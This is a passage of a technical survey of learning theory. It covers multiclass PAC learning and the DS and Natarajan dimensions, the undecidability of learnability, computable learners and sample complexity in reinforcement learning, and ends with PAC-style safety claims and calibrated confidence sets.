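All these guarantees depend on the assumed input distribution, which real inputs may not follow. A testable learner therefore checks the sample first. It may give no answer if the inputs don't look Gaussian, but if it answers, its error guarantee holds whatever the true distribution is. When the inputs are Gaussian, it must answer with high probability. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* combines such a test with the proper query learner. The combined method needs n^Õ(1/ε²) samples and queries, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, while the query learner alone needs only polynomially many.

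## Problems with more than two labels, and problems where learnability is undecidable

Every rule so far has chosen between two labels, but some problems have more. A developer may want to know which policy a request violates, and a language model picks its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands. PAC learning is defined the same way for these problems, with risk as the probability of a wrong label, but the fundamental theorem does not hold in general. With infinitely many labels, a class can be learnable even though uniform convergence fails, and one ERM learner can learn a class that another fails to learn at any sample size.

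### Two learners with zero training error

Suppose that some accounts belong to a coordinated campaign. Each member's label is the complete list of members, and every other account's label is "none". The class contains one rule of this kind for each possible list, where a list names either finitely many accounts or all but finitely many. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) compares two ERM learners for a class of this form.

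The good learner answers "none" for every account until it sees a list among the labels. That one label reveals the correct rule. The learner has error above ε only if members make up more than a fraction ε of the traffic and none of them is in the sample, so 90 examples are enough at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

The bad learner differs only when every label in the sample is "none". It then returns the rule whose list contains every account except those in the sample. This rule also has zero training error, but if there is no campaign and the traffic comes equally from a million accounts, it is wrong on more than 99.99% of new requests after 90 examples. If there are infinitely many accounts, no sample size is enough for this learner. With two labels, the sample sizes that any two ERM learners need differ by a factor of at most about ln(1/ε).

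The graph dimension measures how badly an ERM learner can perform. It is the size of the largest set of points that can be given reference labels so that, for every subset, some rule matches the reference labels on the subset and differs from them on every remaining point. In the example, every finite set of accounts meets this condition with "none" as the reference label, so the graph dimension is infinite. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025) note in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* that a finite graph dimension is equivalent to uniform convergence. They also cite a proof that some learnable classes have no proper learner, so every ERM learner fails on these classes.

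### The Natarajan and DS dimensions

A class Natarajan-shatters a set of points if one can choose two different labels for each point so that, for every way of picking one of the two labels at each point, some rule in the class assigns exactly the picked labels. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest such set.

For example, a rule might assign a severity of low, medium or high using two cutoffs on one feature. For two requests with feature values 0.3 and 0.7, suitable cutoffs produce all four combinations of low or medium for the first and medium or high for the second. Three requests would need at least four levels, because severity never falls as the feature rises. The Natarajan dimension is therefore 2, and with k levels it is k − 1.

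With k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67 log₂ k times the Natarajan dimension, so either one determines whether a class is learnable when k is finite. The campaign class has Natarajan dimension 1, because a list label on one account determines the labels of all the others. This is consistent with the good learner's small sample. In 1989 Natarajan asked whether a finite Natarajan dimension is always enough for learnability when the number of labels is unlimited.

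In *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) constructed a class that has Natarajan dimension 1 but is not learnable, which shows that a finite Natarajan dimension does not guarantee learnability. They also proved that a class is learnable exactly when its Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension is finite.

The DS dimension uses a weaker form of shattering. A pseudo-cube on d points is a finite, non-empty set of labellings in which, for every labelling and every point, another labelling in the set differs at that point and nowhere else. The DS dimension is the size of the largest set of points on which the class's labellings include a pseudo-cube. With two labels, the only pseudo-cube on d points is the set of all 2^d labellings, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension, as does the Natarajan dimension.

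With more labels they can differ. Suppose that a class labels two requests in only six ways:

(1, 2), (3, 2), (3, 4), (5, 4), (5, 6), (1, 6).

Fixing either label leaves exactly two possibilities for the other. The six labellings therefore form a pseudo-cube, and the DS dimension is 2. But no two labels for the first request both occur with the same two labels for the second, so the Natarajan dimension is 1.

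A learner that has to predict each hidden label from the other gets one of the two wrong on average over the six labellings. On a pseudo-cube of d points, it gets at least d/2 wrong on average. This is why a large DS dimension makes learning hard even if the class contains no complete cube. But the pseudo-cube must be finite. Brukhim and colleagues describe a learnable infinite class in which every rule has, at every point, a neighbour that differs from it only at that point.

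A construction that separates the two dimensions further represents labels as the corners of triangles and labellings of three points as the triangles. Changing one label means crossing an edge to the neighbouring triangle. One pattern of 54 triangles and 27 labels gives a pseudo-cube on three points with Natarajan dimension 1. The version for more points uses higher-dimensional shapes from a construction in geometry.

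### One-inclusion graphs and the optimal rate

With two labels, each edge of the one-inclusion graph joins a pair of labellings that differ on one request. With more labels, any number of labellings can agree on every request but one, so an edge can join a group of any size. The learner then chooses one member of each group as its prediction, instead of giving each edge a direction.

Brukhim and colleagues showed that, for DS dimension d, this learner gets at least one of d + 1 hidden labels right, so its average error is at most 1 − 1/(d + 1), which is 95.5% for d = 21. Standard boosting can't start from such a weak learner, so they combined several of these learners into one that returns a short list of candidate labels for each request, and then learned to choose from the list. The resulting sample size was of order d^1.5/ε, ignoring logarithms, while the best lower bound was of order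 d/ε.

Closing the gap depended on a question about density. For a finite set W of labellings, the density is the sum of (size − 1) over all groups, divided by |W|. It equals the average number of hidden labels the learner gets wrong, since the learner's choice in each group is wrong for every member but one. In 2014 Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that the density is at most a constant times the DS dimension. Pabbaraju proved this in 2026 with a constant of 1.

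The proof treats labels as numbers, so a labelling of n requests is a list w₁, …, wₙ. Let d be the DS dimension of W.

1. Every real-valued function on W is a weighted sum of monomials (products of powers of the wᵢ) that each contain at most d of the n variables. This result comes from Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets*. Since the functions on W form a space of dimension |W|, some |W| of these monomials form a basis.
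2. Let Nᵢ be the number of groups whose members can differ only on request i. A monomial without wᵢ takes a single value on each of these groups. The functions with this property form a space of dimension Nᵢ, so at most Nᵢ basis monomials lack wᵢ and at least |W| − Nᵢ contain it.
3. Add this up over all requests. The sum of |W| − Nᵢ is |W| times the density. It is at most the total number of variables in the basis monomials, counted separately for each monomial, which is at most d|W|. Dividing by |W| shows that the density is at most d.

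For the six labellings above, |W| = 6 and N₁ = N₂ = 3, so the density is 1, which is below the DS dimension of 2.

Step 1 holds because W can't be a pseudo-cube on more than d requests. Some labelling in W therefore has no neighbour at some request, so its labels at the other requests identify it within W. By induction, a polynomial in those labels, with at most d variables per term, equals 1 on this labelling and 0 on the rest of W. Removing the labelling and repeating the argument produces enough polynomials to build every function.

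The same result limits the number of labellings. With k labels, a class of DS dimension d can label n requests in at most

Σ C(n, i)(k − 1)^i, summed over i from 0 to d,

ways, and some classes reach this limit. The older bound for the Natarajan dimension has k(k − 1)/2 in place of k − 1, which for ten labels is 45 instead of 9.

Since the density is at most the DS dimension, the majority vote of one-inclusion learners that works for two labels works for any number. The best possible sample size in the realizable setting is of order

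(DS + ln(1/δ))/ε.

*On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) distinguishes dimensions that are finite exactly when a class is learnable from those that also appear in both the upper and lower bounds on sample size. The VC dimension has both properties for two labels, and the DS dimension is now known to have them for any number of labels. However, Pabbaraju shows that for some classes with many labels, m examples can only be compressed to about DS · log m, whereas with two labels the compressed size need not grow with m.

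### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic setting, both dimensions matter. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible sample size is

DS/ε + (Nat + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where Nat is the Natarajan dimension. Cohen and colleagues proved the upper bound with DS^1.5 in the first term, and Pabbaraju's theorem reduces this to DS. For a class with Nat = 10 and DS = 1,000, at δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the first term is 20,000 and the second about 5,800. At ε = 0.005 they are 200,000 and about 584,000. The DS dimension thus dominates at moderate accuracy and the Natarajan dimension at high accuracy.

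The two terms correspond to two stages of the learner. It first finds a short list of candidate labels for each request, using about DS/ε examples. It then chooses a label from each list, and because the lists limit the number of labels, about Nat/ε² examples are enough.

Cohen and colleagues require that whenever a rule in the class is right, its label is almost always on the list. It isn't enough for the list to contain the correct label more often than the best rule predicts it. Suppose that each rule in the class gives every input one fixed label from 0 to 100. The correct label is 0 a third of the time and otherwise equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The list of labels 1 to 100 contains the correct label two thirds of the time, while the best rule, "always 0", is right a third of the time. Yet a learner that has to choose from this list is wrong at least 99.3% of the time.

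Fewer examples are enough if the best rule has a small risk R*. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* that the Natarajan term then shrinks to about R* · Nat/ε², ignoring the dependence on δ. They checked their main theorems in Lean.

### Step-by-step generation and several correct answers

A language model that reasons step by step applies the same rule repeatedly, adding one token to the text so far each time, until it stops. Suppose the whole sequence counts as wrong if any token is wrong. If 1,000 steps failed independently, a 5% error rate per sequence would require an error rate of about 0.005% per token, so longer reasoning would seem to need far more data.

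Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proved a bound on the number of training sequences needed that does not depend on their length. If some rule in a class H of next-token rules generates all the training sequences, then (DS + ln(1/δ))/ε sequences are enough, up to a constant factor, where DS is the DS dimension of H.

For a finite class, this follows from the first bound in the realizable setting, because |H| next-token rules can turn prompts into sequences in at most |H| ways, so ln|H| stays the same. For an infinite class, the proof has to count labellings, and m sequences of T tokens contain mT places where rules can differ, which added a factor of ln T to an earlier bound.

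Li avoids this factor with the parity dimension, which counts only pseudo-cubes whose groups all have an even number of members. The parity dimension is at least the density and at most the DS dimension. It doesn't increase when one moves from single tokens to whole sequences, whereas the DS dimension can, in one example from 2 to at least 3. The theorem assumes that the next-token rule is deterministic and that the training data include every intermediate token, so it doesn't cover a model trained only on final answers.

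Many tasks also have more than one correct answer. For example, a theorem can have several proofs. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) allows up to ℓ correct labels per input. It compares training on the full set of correct labels, on verdicts about labels the learner proposes, and on demonstrations, which each show one correct label, as in supervised fine-tuning of language models.

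Demonstrations can be much less informative than full sets of correct replies or tests of individual replies. Suppose there are three possible replies and two are correct for each request. Under every rule but one, reply 1 is always correct, together with either 2 or 3, depending on the request. Under the remaining rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. Seeing all the correct replies to one request, or testing reply 1 once, shows which case holds, and after that one fixed reply is always correct. But if the demonstrator never shows reply 1, the learner sees only 2s and 3s and can't tell which case holds. It may always be wrong if it answers 1, and it may be guessing if it chooses between 2 and 3 on a new request.

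Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the class of intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules is learnable from full sets. An intersection accepts only the labels that all its rules accept. The number of demonstrations needed can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, compared with 1/ε for full sets. At ε = 0.05 and ℓ = 3, these factors are 8,000 and 20. If the number of correct answers has no limit, no dimension that depends only on finite parts of the class can characterize learnability.

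### Learning without uniform convergence

Vapnik's general learning setting does not require labels. The learner receives examples z from an unknown distribution and must choose a hypothesis h whose loss f(h, z) is low in expectation. Classification and clustering are special cases.

Uniform convergence is sufficient for learning here too, and Vapnik argued that it is also necessary except in trivial cases. In one such case, a single hypothesis has a lower loss than all the others on every possible example, so ERM finds it whatever else the class contains. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) describes how Vapnik excluded these cases with a stricter notion of success for ERM, which is equivalent to a one-sided form of uniform convergence.

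In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues showed that uniform convergence can also fail in non-trivial learnable problems. In a problem of the kind they studied, each hypothesis w is a point in an infinite-dimensional ball of radius 1. An example consists of a point x in the ball and an on/off switch for each coordinate. The loss is the squared distance between w and x, counting only the coordinates that are on.

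Suppose x is always the centre of the ball and each switch is independently on or off with probability 1/2. However large m is, some coordinate is off in all m examples. A hypothesis at distance 1 from the centre along that coordinate has a training loss of zero and an expected loss of 1/2, so ERM can fail. A learner that adds a small penalty for distance from the centre succeeds on every distribution if the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate as m grows.

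The penalty makes the learner stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes its loss. *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, an earlier version of the same work, proves that stability is necessary and sufficient for learning in this setting. Unlike the VC dimension, stability is a property of a learner and doesn't provide a number that one can compute from the class.

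### A problem that the axioms leave open

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability can be undecidable*, showed that no such number exists for the general setting. Their motivating example is a website choosing one advertisement from a pool. Each advertisement appeals to a certain set of people, and the goal is to use a random sample of visitors to find the one whose set contains the largest share of future visitors.

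In the case they analysed, the visitors are numbers between 0 and 1, the learner can choose any finite set of them, and the unknown distribution is concentrated on finitely many numbers. Some finite set therefore has probability 1, and the learner has to return a finite set whose probability is at least 1 − ε. Returning the sample is not enough, because the distribution might be spread over a billion numbers, far more than the sample contains.

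If the visitors were positive whole numbers, the learner could return every number up to the largest in the sample. Then 90 examples would be enough to capture 95% of the probability with 99% confidence, by the same calculation as for the cutoff filter. This fails for numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive one.

Now assume the Continuum Hypothesis and order the numbers between 0 and 1 as in Durst and Dudley's example, so that each has only countably many predecessors. Fix a list of the predecessors of each number. Given a sample, the learner proceeds as follows:

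1. Find the number z in the sample that comes last in this order. All the other sample numbers are on z's list.
2. Find the sample number y that is furthest down z's list.
3. Return z and everything on its list down to y.

The resulting finite set contains the whole sample and depends on only two examples. This is a compression scheme of size 2, so by the general compression bound, 301 examples are enough for the same guarantee.

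Conversely, every learner yields a form of compression. Suppose a learner captures at least two thirds of the probability from m examples, and let the distribution be uniform over 2m numbers. A successful output contains at least 4m/3 of them, so it includes some number the learner has not seen. One can drop that number and recover it from the others. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the size of the continuum determines whether such compression is possible.

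Set theorists write ℵ₁ for the smallest uncountable size, ℵ₂ for the next, and so on. The learner exists exactly when the number of points between 0 and 1 is ℵₖ for some whole number k. If the Continuum Hypothesis holds, that number is ℵ₁ and the learner exists. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), if consistent, allow this but also allow the number to be larger than every ℵₖ, in which case no learner exists. The axioms therefore neither prove nor refute that the problem is learnable.

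This also rules out a dimension like the VC dimension. Finitely many points and rules are enough to verify that the VC dimension is at least d, and such finite facts don't change with the size of the continuum. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, recommends calling the result "independent" and keeping "undecidable" for questions that no computer program can answer.

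### What a computer can learn

The learner in this result is an arbitrary mathematical function. The proof gives no way to compute the ordering it uses, and a single number in the learner's output can have infinitely many digits. In *Learnability*, a reply on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, JS (2019) objects that a model with infinite information in the output is unrealistic. On a computer with 64-bit numbers the problem is trivial, because the learner can output the finite set of all 2^64 numbers, which contains every possible value, without seeing any data.

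Computable PAC learning, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead requires that a computer with unlimited time and memory can run both the learner and the rules it returns. Under this requirement, a finite VC dimension is no longer enough to make a class with two labels learnable. *Find a witness or shatter* describes a class Sterkenburg constructed that has finite VC dimension but no computable learner, even an improper one.

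*Find a witness or shatter* (2023) also shows that a class has a computable learner, possibly an improper one, exactly when its effective VC dimension is finite. The effective VC dimension is the smallest d for which some program takes any d + 1 points and returns a labelling that no rule in the class produces. A class of ordinary VC dimension d misses at least one labelling of any d + 1 points, but there may be no program that finds such a labelling.

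For the linear filter with rational features, the proof based on Radon's theorem gives such a program, so the effective VC dimension equals the ordinary VC dimension.

For some other classes, a computable proper learner exists, but no computable function bounds its sample size. A developer could run the learner but couldn't calculate in advance how many examples to collect. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) therefore separately defines strong computable learning, which also requires a computable sample-size function.

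Even for computable classes, learnability can be undecidable in the sense that Taylor prefers. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) discusses Caro's proof of this. A simple example defines a class from any computer program. For each n such that the program is still running after n steps, the class contains every rule that flags only numbers from 1 to n. The class has finite VC dimension exactly when the program eventually stops. A general method for deciding learnability would therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. It can still be possible to prove whether a particular class, such as the linear filter, is learnable.

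## Guarantees for an agent that learns by acting

In every problem so far, the learner had no influence on which examples it received. Suppose the developer replaces the filter with an agent that handles each request over several steps. It can answer, ask a question, refuse, pass the request to a colleague or close the conversation, and after each step it receives a numerical reward. Learning from such interaction is called reinforcement learning. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, explains why its guarantees are harder to get. The agent's actions determine what data it sees, so the examples are not i.i.d. An agent that refuses every request never finds out how users would have reacted to an answer. Training and use are also not sharply separated, so the mistakes the agent makes while learning count toward its performance.

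### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. At each step the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It then moves to a new state, drawn from a distribution that depends only on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it earns on average.

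In the episodic version, every episode lasts H steps (the horizon), so a value is at most H. In the discounted version, the process never ends, and a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k for some γ below 1. A value is then at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about 10 steps. V* is the highest value any policy can reach from a given state.

Suppose the request agent has 100 states, which summarize the conversation so far, and 5 actions, with H = 10 or γ = 0.9. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. With a simulator, also called a generative model, it can query any state and action at any time, and the queries are independent (Jamieson, *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*). Without a simulator, it learns only about the states it reaches.

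### Three promises

The guarantee closest to ordinary PAC learning applies to the policy an agent returns after a certain number of training episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's value is within ε of the best. The guarantee doesn't cover the rewards earned during training. Kakade considers this a sensible goal when the agent has a simulator or when poor performance during a learning period is acceptable.

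Kakade's own definition counts the time steps t at which the value of the agent's current policy, starting from its current state s_t, is below V*(s_t) − ε. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every ε, δ and MDP, this count is at most a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ. There is no separate training phase, and the limit covers the agent's whole run, however long. But Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, point out that the definition doesn't restrict when the agent acts badly or how badly it acts.

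The definition also fixes ε in advance, so the agent may be ε/2 worse than optimal forever. Many PAC algorithms do stop improving once they reach their target. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, proposed a stronger condition called Uniform-PAC. Let N_ε be the number of episodes in which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best. There must be a polynomial F with

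Pr[ N_ε > F(S, A, H, 1/ε, ln(1/δ)) for some ε > 0 ] ≤ δ.

As in uniform convergence, the "for some" is inside the probability, so with probability at least 1 − δ the limits hold for all ε at once. If F were 10,000/ε², for example, at most a million episodes could each have a loss above 0.1, at most 10,000 a loss above 1, and at most 400 a loss above 5. An agent that satisfies the condition converges to an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ.

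Many papers instead bound the regret, which is the agent's total loss over all episodes compared with the best policy. Dann and colleagues object that regret doesn't distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. In medical treatment, one episode with a loss of 5 adds as much regret as a hundred with a loss of 0.05. Because regret bounds grow with the number of episodes, even an algorithm with an optimal bound could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

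### R-max

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave a simple algorithm that learns in polynomial time. In the discounted setting it works as follows:

1. Mark every pair of a state and an action as unknown. In the agent's model, an unknown pair has the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ).
2. Compute the best policy for this model and follow it.
3. After each action, record the reward and the next state.
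4. Once the agent has tried a pair m times, mark it as known, replace its assumed value with the observed averages and return to step 2.

The agent never decides explicitly to explore. It heads for unknown pairs because the model overvalues them.

To see why this works, suppose m is large enough for the model to be accurate on known pairs. Let q be the probability that the current policy leads to an unknown pair within the horizon. The policy's value in the model is at least V*, since the model is never too pessimistic. Its real value can be lower only if the agent reaches an unknown pair, and then by at most 1/(1 − γ). Apart from small estimation errors, the real value is therefore at least

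V* − q/(1 − γ).

If q is below ε(1 − γ), the policy is within ε of optimal. Otherwise the agent has at least an ε(1 − γ) chance of trying an unknown pair (5% for ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9). It can try unknown pairs at most mSA times before it knows every pair, which limits the number of bad steps. As Brafman and Tennenholtz put it, the agent either performs nearly optimally or learns efficiently.

Strehl and colleagues prove that R-max takes at most on the order of S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) bad steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the request agent at ε = 0.5, that limit is 400 billion steps.

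### The combination lock

Exploring at random can be far worse than R-max. Suppose a lock has 30 positions, with two actions at each. One action leads to the next position, and the other ends the attempt. The only reward comes after 30 correct actions in a row. An agent that acts at random opens the lock with probability 2^(−30) on each attempt, so it needs about 1.07 billion attempts on average.

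*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces this example back at least to Koenig and Simmons and applies it to Q-learning, a standard method that updates an estimated value for each state and action. If the estimates start at zero, failed attempts leave them all at zero, so the agent learns nothing until it happens to guess the whole combination.

The lock is deterministic, so m = 1 is enough for R-max. Each failed attempt reveals one wrong action, which the agent never repeats because the other action at that position still looks better in the model. There are 30 wrong actions, so the agent opens the lock by its 31st attempt.

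*PC-PG* (2020) tested PPO, a widely used learning method, on a harder lock. Uniformly random actions reached the high reward with probability 10^(−H), and each correct step carried a small penalty, while moving to a dead end carried none. PPO solved the two-step lock but failed on longer ones because the penalties led it to the dead ends. Random exploration is adequate in other problems. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) measures its adequacy by the covering length, the number of steps within which an exploration policy visits every state–action pair with probability at least 1/2. A lock's covering length grows exponentially with the number of positions.

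### How much experience is enough

With a simulator, the best possible number of queries for finding a near-optimal policy in a discounted problem is of order

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²),

ignoring logarithms. Without one, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the best possible number of episodes is of order

SAH³/ε².

Both rates assume rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so the maximum total reward is 1/(1 − γ) or H, and ε is measured on that scale. If ε is instead a fraction of that maximum, the second rate becomes SAH/ε².

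For the request agent, let ε be 0.5, which is 5% of the maximum of 10. The first rate gives 500 × 1,000/0.25, or 2 million queries. The second gives 2 million episodes, or 20 million steps. The second total is larger because Zhang and colleagues let the transition probabilities change with the time step, so there are 5,000 distributions to learn instead of 500. In both cases the agent gets about 4,000 observations per distribution, which is H³/ε². A factor of H² comes from the range of the total reward, another H from errors that add up over the steps, and 1/ε² from the biased-coin argument.

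Zhang and colleagues note that in their setting even a simulator can't reduce the order of the sample size. Learning by acting therefore needs about as much data as learning from a simulator, although it requires a carefully designed algorithm. The best earlier bounds had an extra term, which raises the total for this agent to 12 million episodes.

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and the logarithmic factors are very large here. The regret bound of Zhang and colleagues contains the fifth power of ln(SAHK/δ) under a square root, where K is the number of episodes. With δ = 0.01 and a constant of 1, the bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.5 only after about 450 trillion episodes.

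### When there are too many states to count

The rates above depend on the number of states, S, whereas the sample size in supervised learning depends on the capacity of the class and not on the number of possible inputs. If the state consists of 20 yes-or-no features, S is 2^20, and the second rate gives about 21 billion episodes. Kakade describes methods by Kearns, Mansour and Ng that avoid any dependence on S, but their sample size grows exponentially with the horizon. With 5 actions and 10 steps, there are 5^10 action sequences, or about 9.8 million.

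In 2017, Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced a replacement for S called the Bellman rank. The agent starts with a class of candidate value functions, each of which predicts the future reward from every state and action. A candidate's Bellman error is the difference between its current prediction and the sum of the next reward and its prediction one step later. Each time step has a table with a row for each policy the agent could follow to reach that step and a column for each candidate. Each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error at that step when the agent has followed the row's policy to get there. The Bellman rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows in any of these tables.

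The rank is at most S, because a row depends only on how likely the policy is to be in each state. It can be much smaller. For example, if 10 hidden situations generate all the features and the candidates use only the current features, the rank is at most 10, however many combinations of features occur. The agent learns by following the most optimistic remaining candidate and discarding those whose errors show up in the resulting data. Each such round adds a row that is roughly independent of the earlier ones, so the number of rounds depends on the rank instead of S. The sample size is polynomial in the rank, A, H and the logarithm of the number of candidates. The guarantee assumes that the class contains the optimal value function.

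The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies to a wider range of problems. The agent keeps an estimate of the environment and chooses a distribution over policies. Each model in its class is scored by the reward the agent would lose if that model were true, minus λ times the information it would gain, measured by how far the model's predicted observations differ from the estimate's. The agent chooses the distribution that makes the highest score as low as possible, and the coefficient is the resulting score for the worst estimate. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always choose policies that lose little or learn a lot, as in R-max. The regret over T rounds is at most about T times the coefficient, plus λ ln|M|, where |M| is the number of models. The analysis assumes that one of the models is the true environment.

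No quantity as simple as the VC dimension determines which problems an agent can learn by acting. This is true even for bandits, which are problems with a single state where the agent repeatedly picks an action, called an arm, and sees only that arm's reward. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* shows that no combinatorial dimension determines which classes of bandit problems are learnable, even among finite classes. An example suggests why. If one of a million arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, finding it takes about 500,000 tries on average. Adding one arm whose tiny reward encodes the number of the best arm reduces this to two tries.

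### Environments that no model describes fully

The assumption that the class contains a correct model is hard to defend when the environment includes other agents. Suppose two agents play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may lie outside H, so at least one agent's assumption can be false. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, add that agnostic guarantees, the usual remedy, often need too much data to be achievable in reinforcement learning.

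Robust bandits weaken the assumption instead. For each arm, a hypothesis gives a set of distributions that the outcome may follow. In every round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Let V* be the best expected reward that any arm guarantees against the adversary. The regret over T rounds is

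T · V* − (the learner's expected total reward).

Suppose one way of replying earns between 0.4 and 0.9 on average, depending on user behaviour that the hypothesis leaves open, and another earns between 0.5 and 0.6. Then V* is 0.5. The learner doesn't know these ranges at the start, but it has to average about 0.5 in the long run. It doesn't have to earn 0.9, even if users happen to favour the first way of replying.

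Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner whose regret over T rounds grows like √T, up to logarithms. The result applies when arms and outcomes lie in balls, the reward is linear, each hypothesis consists of linear equations for the average outcome, and a further geometric condition holds. No learner can improve on the √T rate. Like R-max, their learner is optimistic. It keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible, plays the arm with the best worst case within that region, and enlarges the region when the observed averages fall clearly outside it. It can enlarge the region only about ln T times. Their first version had regret of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T. Over a million rounds, this reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

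Small changes can make the problem intractable. For example, if the outcomes lie in a simplex instead of a ball, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis.

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, a post with the same title as the paper, Pathak (2026) explains why he wants such results for AI alignment. He expects any superintelligent system to be a learner, because people cannot write down the laws of its environment or exactly what they want from it. He therefore wants learning algorithms that provably need only a feasible amount of data and computation, including in a world that contains the agent itself and others like it.

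The paper calls itself a small step in that direction, and much remains to be done. The true hypothesis must still be in the class, and the more that hypothesis leaves open, the lower V* is and the weaker the guarantee. A bandit also has no states, so no action has lasting consequences. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning with finitely many states, but does not give a computationally efficient algorithm.

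### Mistakes made while learning

In the lock, R-max may take every wrong action once before it succeeds, which is harmless. But the same optimism applies to an action that sends a customer's data to a stranger. R-max assigns that action the maximum value until it has tried it m times, even if the first try earns nothing. With m = 4,000, the agent could leak data 4,000 times in a single state before its estimate changes.

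Other algorithms revise their estimates sooner. UBEV, which Dann and colleagues use to achieve Uniform-PAC, updates after every episode. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each observed average. With this margin at δ = 0.01, the request agent's estimate of the immediate reward for an action that has always earned zero stays at 1, the maximum, until the agent has tried the action 19 times in the same state and time step.

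Irreversible mistakes add little to the PAC-MDP count. Suppose the agent deletes the company's database in its first step and can never earn a reward again. From then on V* is zero, every policy is optimal, and the count stays at one. Kakade states that the guarantee covers only the states the agent visits. Brafman and Tennenholtz observe that an agent without prior knowledge can learn to act well only in states it can return to often enough. They consider their results interesting mainly when every state can always be reached from every other. In the episodic model, each episode starts afresh, so the model leaves out any damage that lasts into the next one.

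A better algorithm can't remove the danger. Suppose an environment has two buttons that look alike. One completes the task, and the other wipes the disk for good. In a second environment, the buttons are swapped. An agent that never presses either button falls short of the optimum at every step, so a PAC-MDP agent must press one with probability at least 1 − δ. Until it does, its experience is the same in both environments, so in at least one of them it wipes the disk with probability at least (1 − δ)/2, or 49.5% for δ = 0.01.

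The agent needs information from outside the learning process to avoid the disaster. If the developer knows which button is dangerous and disables it, the same algorithms apply to the remaining actions, and the guarantee compares the agent with the best policy that uses only those actions. A simulator lets the agent learn what the dangerous button does without causing harm, provided that the simulator reproduces the button's effects.

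## Judging a safety claim that has this form

A developer who has disabled the dangerous button, or trained the agent in a simulator, still has to convince other people that the system is safe to use. The claim often takes the PAC form: with confidence 1 − δ, the failure rate under distribution D is at most ε. PAC learning became a template for safety claims because a claim in this form, unlike "the system is safe", gives a reviewer something to check. It specifies what counts as a failure, which population of cases to count failures over, and how likely it is that an unlucky sample made the claim wrong.

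### Two methods that copy the template

Bounds on the capacity of a large neural network are usually too weak to give a useful ε. But a developer can leave the trained network alone and apply the theory to a single number set afterwards. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, do this with a classifier that returns a set of labels instead of one. Suppose a network estimates, for each policy, the probability that a request violates it. The set C_T(x) contains every policy with an estimated probability of at least e^(−T), so a larger T gives larger sets. The method takes n fresh labelled requests and picks the smallest T whose sets miss at most k of the n correct labels. Write T̂ for this choice and L(C) for the probability that a set misses the correct label of a new request. Then

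Pr[ L(C_T̂) > ε ] ≤ Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to k.

The right-hand side is the chance that n tosses of a coin with heads probability ε give at most k heads. The developer uses the largest k that keeps this chance below δ. With 1,000 requests, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, k is 34 misses. A VC bound that Park and colleagues consider first would not allow any T with fewer than about 6,600 requests.

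The method tries many values of T on the same data, but the proof needs no union bound because raising T can only remove misses. Let T* be the value at which the true error is exactly ε. If the true error at T̂ is higher than ε, then T̂ is below T*, so T* also misses at most k labels in the sample. The proof therefore only has to bound the probability that T* misses at most k labels.

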